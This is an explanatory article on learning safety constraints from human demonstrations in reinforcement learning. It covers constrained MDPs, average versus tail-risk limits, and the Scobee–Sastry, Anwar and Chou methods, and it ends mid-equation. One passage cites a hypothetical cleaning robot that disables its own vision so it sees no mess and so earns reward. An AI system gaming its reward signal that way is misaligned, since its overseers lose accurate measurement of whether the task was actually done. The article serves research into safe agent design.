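# Learning what is safe by observing people, and how it relates to what they intend

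## The problem of safety rules that nobody has written down

Someone who asks a friend to make toast also expects the friend not to break any plates, but hardly anyone says so. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a problem in robotics. A household robot lacks the friend's background understanding, so it has to get the rule about plates another way. Usually a designer writes the rule into the program. The alternative, called inverse constraint learning or inverse constrained reinforcement learning, is to record people working in kitchens and infer from what they avoid what they treat as off limits.

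The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes this process as a series of steps. At each step the learner, called the *agent*, observes the *state* of its surroundings and picks an *action*. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*, that scores how well the action served the task. In the kitchen, the state would include the positions of the bread, the toaster, the plates and the robot's arm, and an action would be one small movement of that arm. The reward might be ten points when the toast lands on a plate, with a small deduction for every second before that. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward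 over the long run.

That reward does not account for broken plates. The designer could subtract points for them, but the robot would still knock a plate off the counter if the time saved earned more points than the breakage lost. Many designers therefore keep a second number, the *cost*, which scores how unsafe an action or situation is. In this example, the cost is one for each broken plate and zero otherwise. A *constraint* is a limit on behaviour that holds however much reward the agent could gain by breaking it. In the standard model, the constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises expected reward while keeping its expected total cost under a threshold. "Expected" means averaged over many runs, so the model can tolerate an occasional broken plate. A limit that tolerates occasional violations is a *soft constraint*, while a *hard constraint* allows none.

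### Why hand-written costs go wrong

Researchers still write safety costs by hand. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing challenges for robot hands, offers costs for excessive joint motion, contact between the hands, motor power and risk to particular joints. The total at each step is a weighted sum, $c_t = \sum_k \alpha_k c_{k,t}$, and the sum over an episode must stay under a limit $d$. Somebody has to choose the components, the weights $\alpha_k$ and the limit. This is manageable for piano playing, where the dangers are few and mechanical, but a kitchen has more dangers.

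The simplest way to get safety rules wrong is to leave one out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward includes no penalty for doing so. The designer can add one, but the room also has electrical sockets to short out and walls to damage, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such disruption in advance. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) cites a real case in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Users would probably do no better than designers at filling the gaps because, as Kim and colleagues point out, people easily forget to state rules that a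 human helper would understand anyway.

Other rules have no single correct value. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the gap between cars when one merges onto a highway. Drivers can safely leave a small gap in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but they need a much larger one in bad weather and fast, sparse traffic. A single minimum distance will be wrong in one of these situations, and a designer who tries to set a distance for every combination of weather, speed and congestion again has to list every case.

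Even a written safety rule has to refer to something a machine can measure, and that measurement may not match the danger. In another example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess might disable its own vision. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that existing vehicle safety standards do not define safety in a form that a designer could put into a reward function. Designers of driving agents choose their own measures, typically a penalty for collisions. Some scale the penalty by the car's speed at impact, and some extend it to near collisions. A penalty for collisions alone ignores risks that don't end in a crash, so a driver who tailgates for an hour without crashing scores the same as one who keeps a safe distance.

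The size of the penalty is also a guess. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) checks such guesses by calculating the number of kilometres per collision at which driving earns the same expected reward as staying parked. If a reward function gives one point per kilometre, subtracts 100 for a collision and gives nothing for standing still, driving breaks even at one collision every 100 kilometres, which would be unacceptable for a human driver. With a higher penalty, however, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then it never improves. The paper proposes basing the final penalty on the level of risk that people would accept in the real world, but starting training with a smaller penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

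### Learning a prohibition instead of a reward

Rewards are hard to write for much the same reasons, and the standard solution is to show the behaviour and let an algorithm work out the reward. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The person or program whose behaviour the algorithm observes is the *demonstrator*, and a *demonstration* is one recorded sequence of states and actions.

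Inverse constraint learning infers prohibitions from demonstrations, usually taking the reward as known. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) observe that most tasks require doing one thing while avoiding certain others. The thing to do is often easy to encode, and their method learns only what to avoid. In their cartoon example, two bridges lead to a goal, and the agent receives more reward the sooner it arrives. The demonstrator takes the longer route over the upper bridge because there is a lion on the lower one. The simulator in which the agent trains has no lion, so an agent that only maximises reward will learn to take the lower bridge, and in the real world the lion will eat it. An agent that compares its own best route with the demonstrator's can conclude that the lower bridge is off limits, without learning why. All inverse constraint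 learning relies on this comparison. When the known reward favours an action that the demonstrator avoids, the algorithm treats that action as possibly prohibited.

When a demonstrator always avoids a route, either a constraint or a penalty could explain it. "Never use the lower bridge" and "using the lower bridge loses points" predict the same behaviour in the setting where the demonstrations were made, and may differ only when the setting changes. Liu and colleagues show this with two abstract routes, pictured here as a robot's paths through a kitchen. The short route earns 10 points but swings the robot's arm past a stack of plates. The long route earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes it. A constraint that forbids the short route explains this choice, but so does any penalty slightly above 1, such as 1.5, which reduces the short route to 8.5. If the task changes so that the long route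 earns only 8, an agent that learned the constraint still takes the long route, while one that learned the 1.5-point penalty swings its arm past the plates because 8.5 is more than 8.

This arithmetic does not prove that the constraint is the better guess, because if the demonstrator only mildly disliked the short route, the penalty carried over correctly and the constraint is too strict. Researchers preferred constraints because of the cases they had in mind. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) wrote in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* that a self-driving car must avoid collisions absolutely, which a penalty for collisions does not express. Researchers also wanted to learn a rule once and reuse it. A car has to keep clear of an accident scene wherever it is heading, and a kitchen robot should avoid breaking plates whether it is serving food or clearing up. Amodei and colleagues had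 made a similar point about side effects, which can be more alike than the tasks that produce them. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

### From 2018 to the present

Parts of the idea are much older. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace inverse reinforcement learning back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which objective a given control law optimises. They also list robotics papers from 2005 onwards that learned particular kinds of constraint, such as the order of steps in a task or the geometry of a movement. In 2018, Chou and colleagues posed the more general problem of finding one unknown constraint that holds across many tasks. Their demonstrator can be any agent that obeys every constraint and scores within a fixed factor of the best possible. The algorithm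 generates alternatives to the demonstration that would have scored better while obeying every known constraint. Each of these must therefore break the unknown one.

That leaves many candidate constraints, and Scobee and Sastry developed a way to rank them by how probable each makes the observed behaviour. They tested it on simulated agents in a grid and on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also wrongly marked three squares.

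Both methods needed a model of how actions change the state. Anwar and colleagues removed that requirement in 2021 by training a neural network to classify combinations of state and action as permitted or forbidden, using demonstrations from simulated agents. To test whether a learned constraint transfers, they took one learned from a simulated four-legged robot and imposed it on a copy with two disabled legs and on a much simpler robot with a different task. Both robots matched the demonstrator's performance. Constraints from two rival methods also prevented every violation, but they forbade so much that the robots received less reward than robots trained with no constraint. The absence of violations is therefore weak evidence on its own that an algorithm has found the right rule.

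In 2023, Kim and colleagues combined several tasks, again using programs as demonstrators, which they trained under the constraint that the algorithm then had to find. When Liu and colleagues surveyed the field, their table of methods had 18 entries. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, divide such methods into two families. Methods from control theory use the mathematical conditions that optimal behaviour must satisfy, but typically assume that the designer knows the system's dynamics. Methods from reinforcement learning don't need that knowledge, but they require exploration during which the agent may violate the constraint. Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches so that the algorithm needs only safe demonstrations. They tested this method in simulation, on demonstrations that they generated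 by solving an optimisation problem.

Some researchers no longer try to recover the rule itself. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems" and aim only for an agent that is about as safe as the demonstrator. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) likewise assesses the safety of individual states, including those that no demonstration covers, instead of recovering the constraint.

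### What people do and what they mean

This work raises two questions: whether an algorithm can infer a notion of safety from watching people, and whether that notion is the one those people intend. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list four things that researchers mean by "safe" reinforcement learning. Two of them are keeping to constraints and matching human intention, and an agent can do either without the other. Experiments with programs as demonstrators mostly address the first question, because the researchers wrote the true constraint themselves and can check the inferred constraint against it. They can't do this when the demonstrators are people whose constraints nobody has written down.

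Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s², because its engine cannot. Their definition counts both limits as constraints, which is reasonable for predicting what the car will do, but only the speed limit is a rule that anyone meant the driver to follow.

Observation can also miss something that a person cares about a lot. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), a robot infers the preferences of a simulated person, Alice, from how she left a room. In one test, a vase stands in the robot's path but far from any route Alice would sensibly take. The algorithm gives almost no weight to broken vases, and the robot breaks this one. Likewise, someone who makes toast at the far end of the kitchen provides no evidence about the plates. The robot's failure depends on the algorithm knowing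 where Alice started. When it has to consider many possible starting points, some of her possible routes pass the vase, so the intact vase is evidence that she avoided it.

People's behaviour is therefore only one of three sources of evidence about what they count as safe. The second is their judgement of behaviour. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that real safety requirements are often subjective and hard to specify, and that expert demonstrations are expensive to collect. In their approach, annotators compare two recorded runs, or label a run safe or unsafe. They can judge a run in which plates break, which a careful demonstrator would never supply. A *learned safety signal* is a cost, constraint or classifier of unsafe behaviour that researchers fit to either kind of human data.

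Language models have made written safety rules easier to use. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model receives a description of what counts as unsafe and writes a short program that returns 0 for safe situations and 1 for unsafe ones. The model is also instructed to be somewhat conservative and to treat near misses as unsafe. The designer doesn't have to write the program, but somebody still has to think of each hazard when writing the description.

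## Safety as a limit on average harm

An agent needs to know how much cost is acceptable, whether a designer or a language model wrote the cost function or an algorithm inferred it from demonstrations. In a constrained Markov decision process, this is a limit on the average cost. Liu and colleagues define inverse constraint learning within this model, so an algorithm that uses their definition cannot learn a notion of safety that the model cannot express.

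The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost and $d$ is the limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over all the runs the policy could produce, which differ in the starting state, the agent's random choices and how the surroundings respond. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a plate that breaks at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a plate.

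### A price for harm

Algorithms usually turn this into a problem without a constraint, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected reward and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected cost. The agent then solves

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

The *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. During training, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above $d$ and lowers it when the average is below.

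With a hand-written penalty, the designer has to choose how heavily to penalize harm. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot work out in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A constraint lets the designer specify that level and leaves the algorithm to find the penalty.

The form is popular largely because the mathematics is easy. Define the *occupancy measure* of a policy as the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action:

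$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The expected cost is then $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, and the expected reward has the same form. Both are linear in $\rho_\pi$, so if the robot swings its arm past the plates twice as often, those swings contribute twice as much cost. When there are finitely many states and actions, the problem is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that existing learning algorithms need little change because cost and reward have the same structure. Their survey covers far more algorithms for expected cost than for any other formulation.

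The best policy under such a limit can involve acting at random. Suppose a fast route through the kitchen earns 10 points and breaks 0.2 plates on average, a slow route earns 9 and breaks none, and the limit is 0.1 plates. The best policy chooses between the routes at random, taking each half the time. The matching penalty is 5 points per plate, which makes both routes worth 9, so a robot that maximises reward minus the penalty could take the fast route every time and exceed the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes this point with a two-state example and notes that random behaviour is hard to defend to people who want accountability. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) covers a wider class of problems, including constrained ones, and shows that no fixed reward on states and actions can express them all.

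### Two policies with the same average

Suppose that at each breakfast, policy A has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking one plate, and policy B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pulling down a cupboard and breaking 100 plates. If each broken plate has a cost of 1, the expected cost per breakfast is 0.1 for both policies, so any limit $d$ allows both or neither. The Lagrange multiplier does not help, because it depends only on the average cost.

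The tie between A and B is correct if the only harm is the cost of replacing crockery and the household will eat thousands of breakfasts, since the two policies will then cost about the same. But if B's rare failure is a house fire, few people would call the policies equally safe, even if the fire damage were valued at exactly a hundred plates.

People care about the worst case as well as the average. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below the charge in its battery. A car that meets this limit only on average will strand its driver on some trips, and charge left over from other trips won't help.

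In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) looked for such cases among simulated robots. They trained policies with standard algorithms, ran each policy 100 times, and compared its average cost with the average of the ten runs with the highest cost. The limit on average cost was 25. On one navigation task, a policy trained with constrained policy optimisation had an average cost of 19, within the limit, but its worst ten runs averaged 139. The worst ten runs of the other policies in that comparison averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit, but those policies also exceeded the limit on average. Their results are therefore as much evidence that the algorithms failed to meet the limit as that the limit was the wrong one.

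The formula also fixes the trade-off between severity and frequency. A harm a hundred times worse is acceptable if it is a hundred times rarer. This holds at any severity, so a policy that causes harm of one million in one run in ten million would have the same average as A. *SteinGate* (2026) objects that a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs. A household might accept the broken plates but still refuse the fire at those odds.

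The sum also doesn't record whether anyone can undo the damage. A broken plate and a permanent scar count equally if the designer gives them the same number, and discounting can make a permanent injury late in a run count for less than a trivial one at the start. A plate sliding off the counter adds nothing to the sum until it breaks, even if the robot can no longer catch it. One proposal, which Wachi and colleagues trace to Moldovan and Abbeel in 2012, requires that the agent always be able to return to its initial safe state. Ray and colleagues object that this prohibits good irreversible actions along with bad ones. It would prohibit making toast, for example, because that can't be undone.

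Acceptable risk depends on the context, but $d$ is a single number. A family may tolerate a broken plate on most mornings but not when a toddler is crawling on the floor. The designer can partly address this by assigning a higher cost to breakages near a toddler, if the robot's state description includes toddlers. If the cost only counts broken plates, the average covers mornings with and without the toddler, so the robot can be careless on the few dangerous mornings and still stay within the limit by breaking fewer plates on the others.

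### Who chooses the limit and the unit

Ray and colleagues describe $d$ as "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that someone picks before training. Tetteh and Fleming set it to 25 for every task, with runs of up to 1,000 steps. For the simulated walking and running robots, each step above a speed threshold counts as 1 toward the limit, so the limit allows an average of 25 speeding steps per run. For the navigating robots, the same limit applies to violations such as entering a hazard, and 25 is unlikely to be the right number for both.

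Designers must also choose what the cost measures. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around some tyres, and measured cost as the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. That is sensible for tyres, but on a road it would count hitting a pedestrian and hitting a tyre as equally bad whenever the car lost the same energy. The robot in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) instead incurs cost when it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, before any collision.

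If there is only one kind of harm, the unit does not matter, because doubling every cost and doubling $d$ leaves the problem unchanged. With several kinds of harm on one scale, somebody has to decide how many broken plates are as bad as a scald, and then how much total harm is acceptable per run. The manufacturer, a regulator and the kitchen's owner could reasonably give different answers, and the mathematics gives no basis for choosing between them. Recorded behaviour, such as how people drive, might help to estimate a limit, but someone would still have to decide whether the drivers' level of risk is acceptable.

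Setting $d$ to zero does have a clear meaning if costs are never negative. The limit on average cost then becomes a hard constraint that every run must have zero cost, apart from runs with probability zero.

### Other kinds of limit

Hard constraints can also allow some cost, as long as no run exceeds a limit. If $C$ is the total cost of a run and $\ell$ is the limit, the constraint is $P(C\le \ell)=1$. If $\ell$ is 10, policy A passes and policy B fails, however rare its disaster is. The constraint doesn't average over runs, so a policy can't make up for a severe harm by making it rare. A hard limit can also apply at each step, $c(s_t,a_t)\le \ell_t$, and Wachi and colleagues point out that a limit that changes over time can represent a speed limit that changes along a road. Hard constraints usually lower the reward a policy can achieve. For example, if every movement in a kitchen has some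 tiny chance of breaking a plate, a robot that must never break one has to stand still.

A *chance constraint* instead limits the probability that the cost exceeds $\ell$: $P(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon$. It limits how often serious harm happens, but not how far a run's cost goes beyond $\ell$. With $\ell$ at 10, a cost of 11 and a cost of 11,000 count the same. The choice of $\ell$ can also reverse the ranking. If any harm counts as a violation, 10% of A's runs are violations but only 0.1% of B's are, so B looks safer.

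To take account of the size of the worst outcomes, researchers use *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Tetteh and Fleming's average over the worst tenth is one version. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of runs do not exceed. The two example policies compare as follows.

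| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of any harm | 10% | 0.1% |
| Probability of harm above 10 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Average of the worst 10% of runs | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 10 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% of runs | 1 | 100 |
| Worst possible run | 1 | 100 |

The average harm over the worst tenth of runs is also the same for both policies. Every run in A's worst tenth causes harm of 1, and B's worst tenth contains one disaster of size 100 for every 99 harmless runs, which also averages 1. The averages differ only if $\alpha$, the fraction of runs counted as worst, is smaller than a tenth, so whoever chooses $\alpha$ needs some idea of how rare the disaster is.

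None of these limits distinguishes reversible from irreversible harm, which requires changing the cost itself. Liu and colleagues describe costs on whole trajectories, $c(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the full sequence of states and actions. Such a cost need not be a sum over steps. It could ignore a burner that the robot left on and later turned off, but penalise one that was still on at the end. It could also depend on anything else that happened in the run, which addresses much of the problem of context.

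Liu and colleagues still limit the average of this cost, so a trajectory cost that adds up the damage gives A and B the same average. Other trajectory costs can distinguish them. For example, if a run costs 1 when its total harm exceeds $\ell$ and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of exceeding $\ell$. A chance constraint, which limits this probability, is therefore an expected-cost constraint with a different cost.

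### The case for the average

Defenders of expected cost can handle severity the same way, by giving severe harms larger numbers. If B's disaster counts as 10,000 instead of 100, its expected cost is 10, and a limit of 0.1 would allow B only if the disaster happened in at most one run in 100,000. The model also allows several costs, each with its own limit, so the designer can set one limit for plates and a much lower one for fires without putting them on a single scale.

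How much of safety a limit on average harm can capture depends on human judgements as well as mathematics. Ray and colleagues argue that cost functions can express a vast range of constraints, based on the *reward hypothesis*, the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the requirements that goals must meet for this to hold. Some attitudes to safety are hard to express as costs. For example, someone who would refuse any chance of a fire, however small, no matter how many plates it saved from breaking, is not assigning a finite cost to fires.

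Expected cost is also comparatively easy to estimate, since the average over a sample of runs will do. Tail measures rely on the few runs in which something went wrong. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that the usual estimates for chance constraints and conditional value at risk become unstable as the permitted probability of violation shrinks. They propose a bound that needs only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost:

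$$P(C\ge \ell)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}\qquad\text{for }\ell>\mu.$$

This bound is cautious. For policy B, which has a variance of 9.99, the bound on the probability of harm above 10 is about 9%, while the true probability is 0.1%.

Rare disasters weaken the argument from estimation, however, because they make the average hard to estimate too. A test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing B's disaster, and then the estimated mean and variance are both zero. Measuring B's expected cost as precisely as A's takes about 111 times as many runs. Raising the cost of the disaster to 10,000 does not help if no disaster occurs in training.

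A better argument for limiting the average is that stricter limits can sacrifice too much reward. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint on navigation tasks with many hazards. With tighter constraints, the robots earned almost no reward, and the worst tenth of runs still caused several times the permitted harm. But in the walking and running tasks, several methods brought the worst tenth within the limit and kept the reward high. One of them was the ordinary average limit with a lower value of $d$, although that comparison used a single training run per setting. A strict enough limit on the average may be sufficient where safe and successful runs are common.

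Expected cost remains the standard definition. *SGPC* (November 2026) uses the discounted version. Vignola and colleagues use the undiscounted version, which they call "classical", and leave constraints on individual states to future work. They prove that, under certain assumptions and with high probability, their algorithm keeps the agent safe in every training episode, meaning that the expected cost of each episode's policy is at most $d$. The car can still have a bad crash in any episode.

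## Inferring what is forbidden from what people avoid

Every limit on harm, whether it applies to the average or to the worst run, needs a cost function that identifies the harm. When nobody has written one, inverse constraint learning tries to infer it from the options that a demonstrator passed up. Suppose a waiter can carry trays from the kitchen to the terrace by three routes, which take one, two and three minutes, and he always takes the two-minute route. If he only wants to arrive quickly, a rule against the one-minute route could explain why he doesn't take it. His avoiding the three-minute route doesn't suggest a rule, because a waiter in a hurry would avoid it anyway.

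This inference only works if the reward, here speed, is known, and if the waiter pursues it competently and obeys the rule. If he takes the two-minute route because he likes the view, the algorithm will still infer that the one-minute route is forbidden. Algorithms differ in how competent they assume the demonstrator to be, which affects how much they can infer from the routes he didn't take.

### Which constraint makes the behaviour most probable

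Scobee and Sastry assume a demonstrator who usually picks good routes but sometimes picks worse ones. Their model, which they take from work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, makes the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ proportional to the exponential of its total reward $R(\tau)$:

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\beta R(\tau')}.$$

The normalising sum $Z$ runs over every possible trajectory and makes the probabilities add up to one. $\beta$ measures how consistently the demonstrator picks the best trajectory. At $\beta=0$ he chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large he almost always picks the best one.

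Let the waiter's reward be minus the number of minutes, so the routes have rewards of −1, −2 and −3, and set $\beta=1$. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, which add up to 0.55. With no constraint, the model predicts that he takes the quick route 67% of the time, the middle route 24% and the slow route 9%.

A constraint $C$ removes trajectories from the sum. The remaining trajectories keep their exponentials, but the sum shrinks to $Z(C)$, so each of them becomes more probable. If the $N$ recorded trips are independent, and $\beta$ is absorbed into the reward, their joint probability is

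$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{Z(C)}$$

as long as $C$ permits every one of them. If $C$ rules out even one recorded trip, the probability is zero.

The numerators are the same for every constraint, so a constraint can raise this probability only by shrinking $Z(C)$. The best constraint therefore forbids as much as possible of what the demonstrator would probably have done without it, and nothing that he actually did. If all constraints were equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule makes this one the most probable explanation of the recordings. The possibilities for the waiter are as follows.

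| Routes off limits | Normalising sum | Probability of the two-minute route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.553 | 0.24 |
| Three-minute route | 0.503 | 0.27 |
| One-minute route | 0.185 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.135 | 1 |

Forbidding the one-minute route triples the probability of what the waiter did, while forbidding the three-minute route hardly changes it, which agrees with common sense. But the last row has the highest probability, because a waiter with only one route left is certain to take it. In every problem of this kind, removing a trajectory that nobody demonstrated shrinks the sum, so the constraint with the highest likelihood is the one that forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do. A robot that learned this way from a single recording of someone making toast could only repeat those exact movements.

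More recordings do not necessarily help. With $\beta=1$, ten trips by the two-minute route are 23 times as probable if both alternatives are forbidden as if only the quick one is. It is then fair to infer that the slow route is forbidden, since a waiter who was free to use it would take it on about a quarter of his trips. If he is more consistent than that, the recordings are very little evidence against the slow route. With $\beta=5$, he would take the two-minute route with probability 0.993 even if only the quick route were forbidden. Whether we infer that the slow route is forbidden therefore depends on how consistent we assume the waiter is, as well as on what he does.

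The algorithm also needs a preference for small constraints. Scobee and Sastry considered adding a penalty for size, but the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, so they build the constraint up in steps. Each candidate forbids a single state, a single action or a single *feature*, which is a measurable property of the situation, such as a wet floor. The algorithm calculates what share of the predicted trajectories would violate each candidate, discards every candidate that a demonstration violates, and adds the remaining one with the largest share. Then it repeats the process. This does not always find the best combination, but they prove that two steps remove at least 75% as much probability as the best pair of constraints, and that the figure never falls below 63% for any number of steps.

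The procedure stops when one more constraint would barely improve the match between the predicted and recorded behaviour. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a waiter who always takes the same route is minus the logarithm of that route's predicted probability. With $\beta=1$, forbidding the quick route lowers the divergence by 1.09, and forbidding the slow one lowers it by another 0.31. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm stops when the improvement is 0.1 or less, so it would forbid both routes. A threshold of 0.5 would leave the slow route allowed, and we can't tell from the waiter's behaviour which threshold is right.

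### Volunteers on an open floor

Their first test used simulated demonstrators on a nine-by-nine grid. They generated 100 trajectories from the probability model, so the demonstrators fitted the algorithm's assumptions exactly. The algorithm correctly found constraints on features, actions and states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because demonstrators heading for the bottom right corner would rarely make that move anyway. In other runs with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the predictions matched the recordings closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

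The second test used recordings of people crossing a floor, which the researchers divided into squares one foot wide. They first applied inverse reinforcement learning to recordings made while the floor was empty, which gave them a reward based on distance. They then ran the algorithm on recordings of the 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, to find which squares had become off limits. The algorithm marked only part of the obstacle, but that was enough for the model to predict that people would rarely enter the rest. It also wrongly marked three squares of open floor. A lower threshold would have covered more of the obstacle, but could also have marked more open floor by mistake.

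This is better evidence than the grid, because the volunteers did not choose their steps with a formula. But the case is unusually easy, because the recordings of the empty floor supplied the reward and the algorithm only had to account for what had changed. For cooking, the equivalent would be recordings of people in a kitchen where broken plates don't matter, and no such recordings exist. The method also requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. If one volunteer had stepped on a corner of the obstacle, the algorithm could not have marked that square as forbidden, even if the other 15 had avoided it.

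### An agent that searches for the alternatives

An algorithm can check 81 squares one at a time, but it can't do this for a robot whose joints move continuously. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of candidates with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, which outputs a number near 1 for permitted combinations of state and action and near 0 for forbidden ones. The difference $1-\zeta_\theta$ serves as the cost. This leaves the problem of the normalising sum, since nobody can list every trajectory of such a robot. Their solution is to train an agent and see which trajectories it prefers. Training alternates between two steps:

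1. In the policy step, the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, with some randomness, while keeping its expected cost under a small threshold. The cost comes from the current version of the network.
2. In the constraint step, the algorithm compares the agent's runs with the demonstrations. It raises the network's output where the demonstrator went and lowers it where the agent went.

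The second step adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\Big[\underset{\text{demonstrations}}{\text{average}}\,\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\;-\;\underset{\text{agent's runs}}{\text{average}}\,\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\Big],$$

where $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the network's outputs along a trajectory $\tau$, and both sets of trajectories stay fixed during the step. The second term estimates how the change would affect the logarithm of the normalising sum. When the agent and the demonstrator behave alike, the two terms cancel and the network stops changing.

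In the restaurant, the first agent would mostly take the one-minute route. The waiter never does, so the network lowers its rating of that route. The next agent would mostly take the two-minute route but would sometimes try the slow one, and the network would start to lower its rating of the slow route too. To counter this, Anwar and colleagues add a penalty for every trajectory that the network treats as forbidden. The penalty serves the same purpose as the stopping threshold, and somebody again has to choose its size.

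The method is meant to learn hard constraints, which must never be violated, but the agent can't be trained under one. The network's output never reaches 1, so every action has some small cost, and a limit of zero would rule out every policy. The agent therefore trains under a limit on expected cost that is above zero.

All the demonstrators were simulated agents. In one test, an agent earns three points whenever it drives onto certain tiles of a rectangular track. The designer wants it to drive laps, but an agent with no constraint earns more by moving back and forth on one tile. The demonstrator drove laps, and an agent with the learned constraint matched its performance. Two other tests used simulated robots, one resembling a cheetah and one with four legs. Both move more easily backwards than forwards, and the hidden rule forbade going more than three units behind the starting line. The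 agents again did as well as the demonstrators, but so did a rival method adapted from imitation learning, one of the two whose constraints proved far too strict on other robots.

### Better routes that nobody took

An agent that searches by trial and error can break the unknown rule while it learns, so methods from control theory calculate the alternatives instead. Chou and colleagues' 2018 method assumes that each demonstration is at or near the best possible, so it treats every better route that obeys the known limits as a violation. In the waiter example, the one-minute route is therefore certainly off limits. The assumption implies nothing about the three-minute route, so there is no reason to forbid it.

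The waiter's alternatives are easy to list, but a moving robot has infinitely many, so the algorithm samples them with a technique called hit-and-run. It starts with a trajectory that is better than the demonstration, picks a random direction, changes the trajectory in that direction by a random amount that keeps it better than the demonstration, and repeats. In the long run, this samples all the better trajectories evenly.

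A better trajectory must contain a violation, but this does not show where along the trajectory the violation occurs. Chou and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells and let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A solver looks for values that satisfy

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}}O(z)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{better trajectory}}O(z)\ge 1$$

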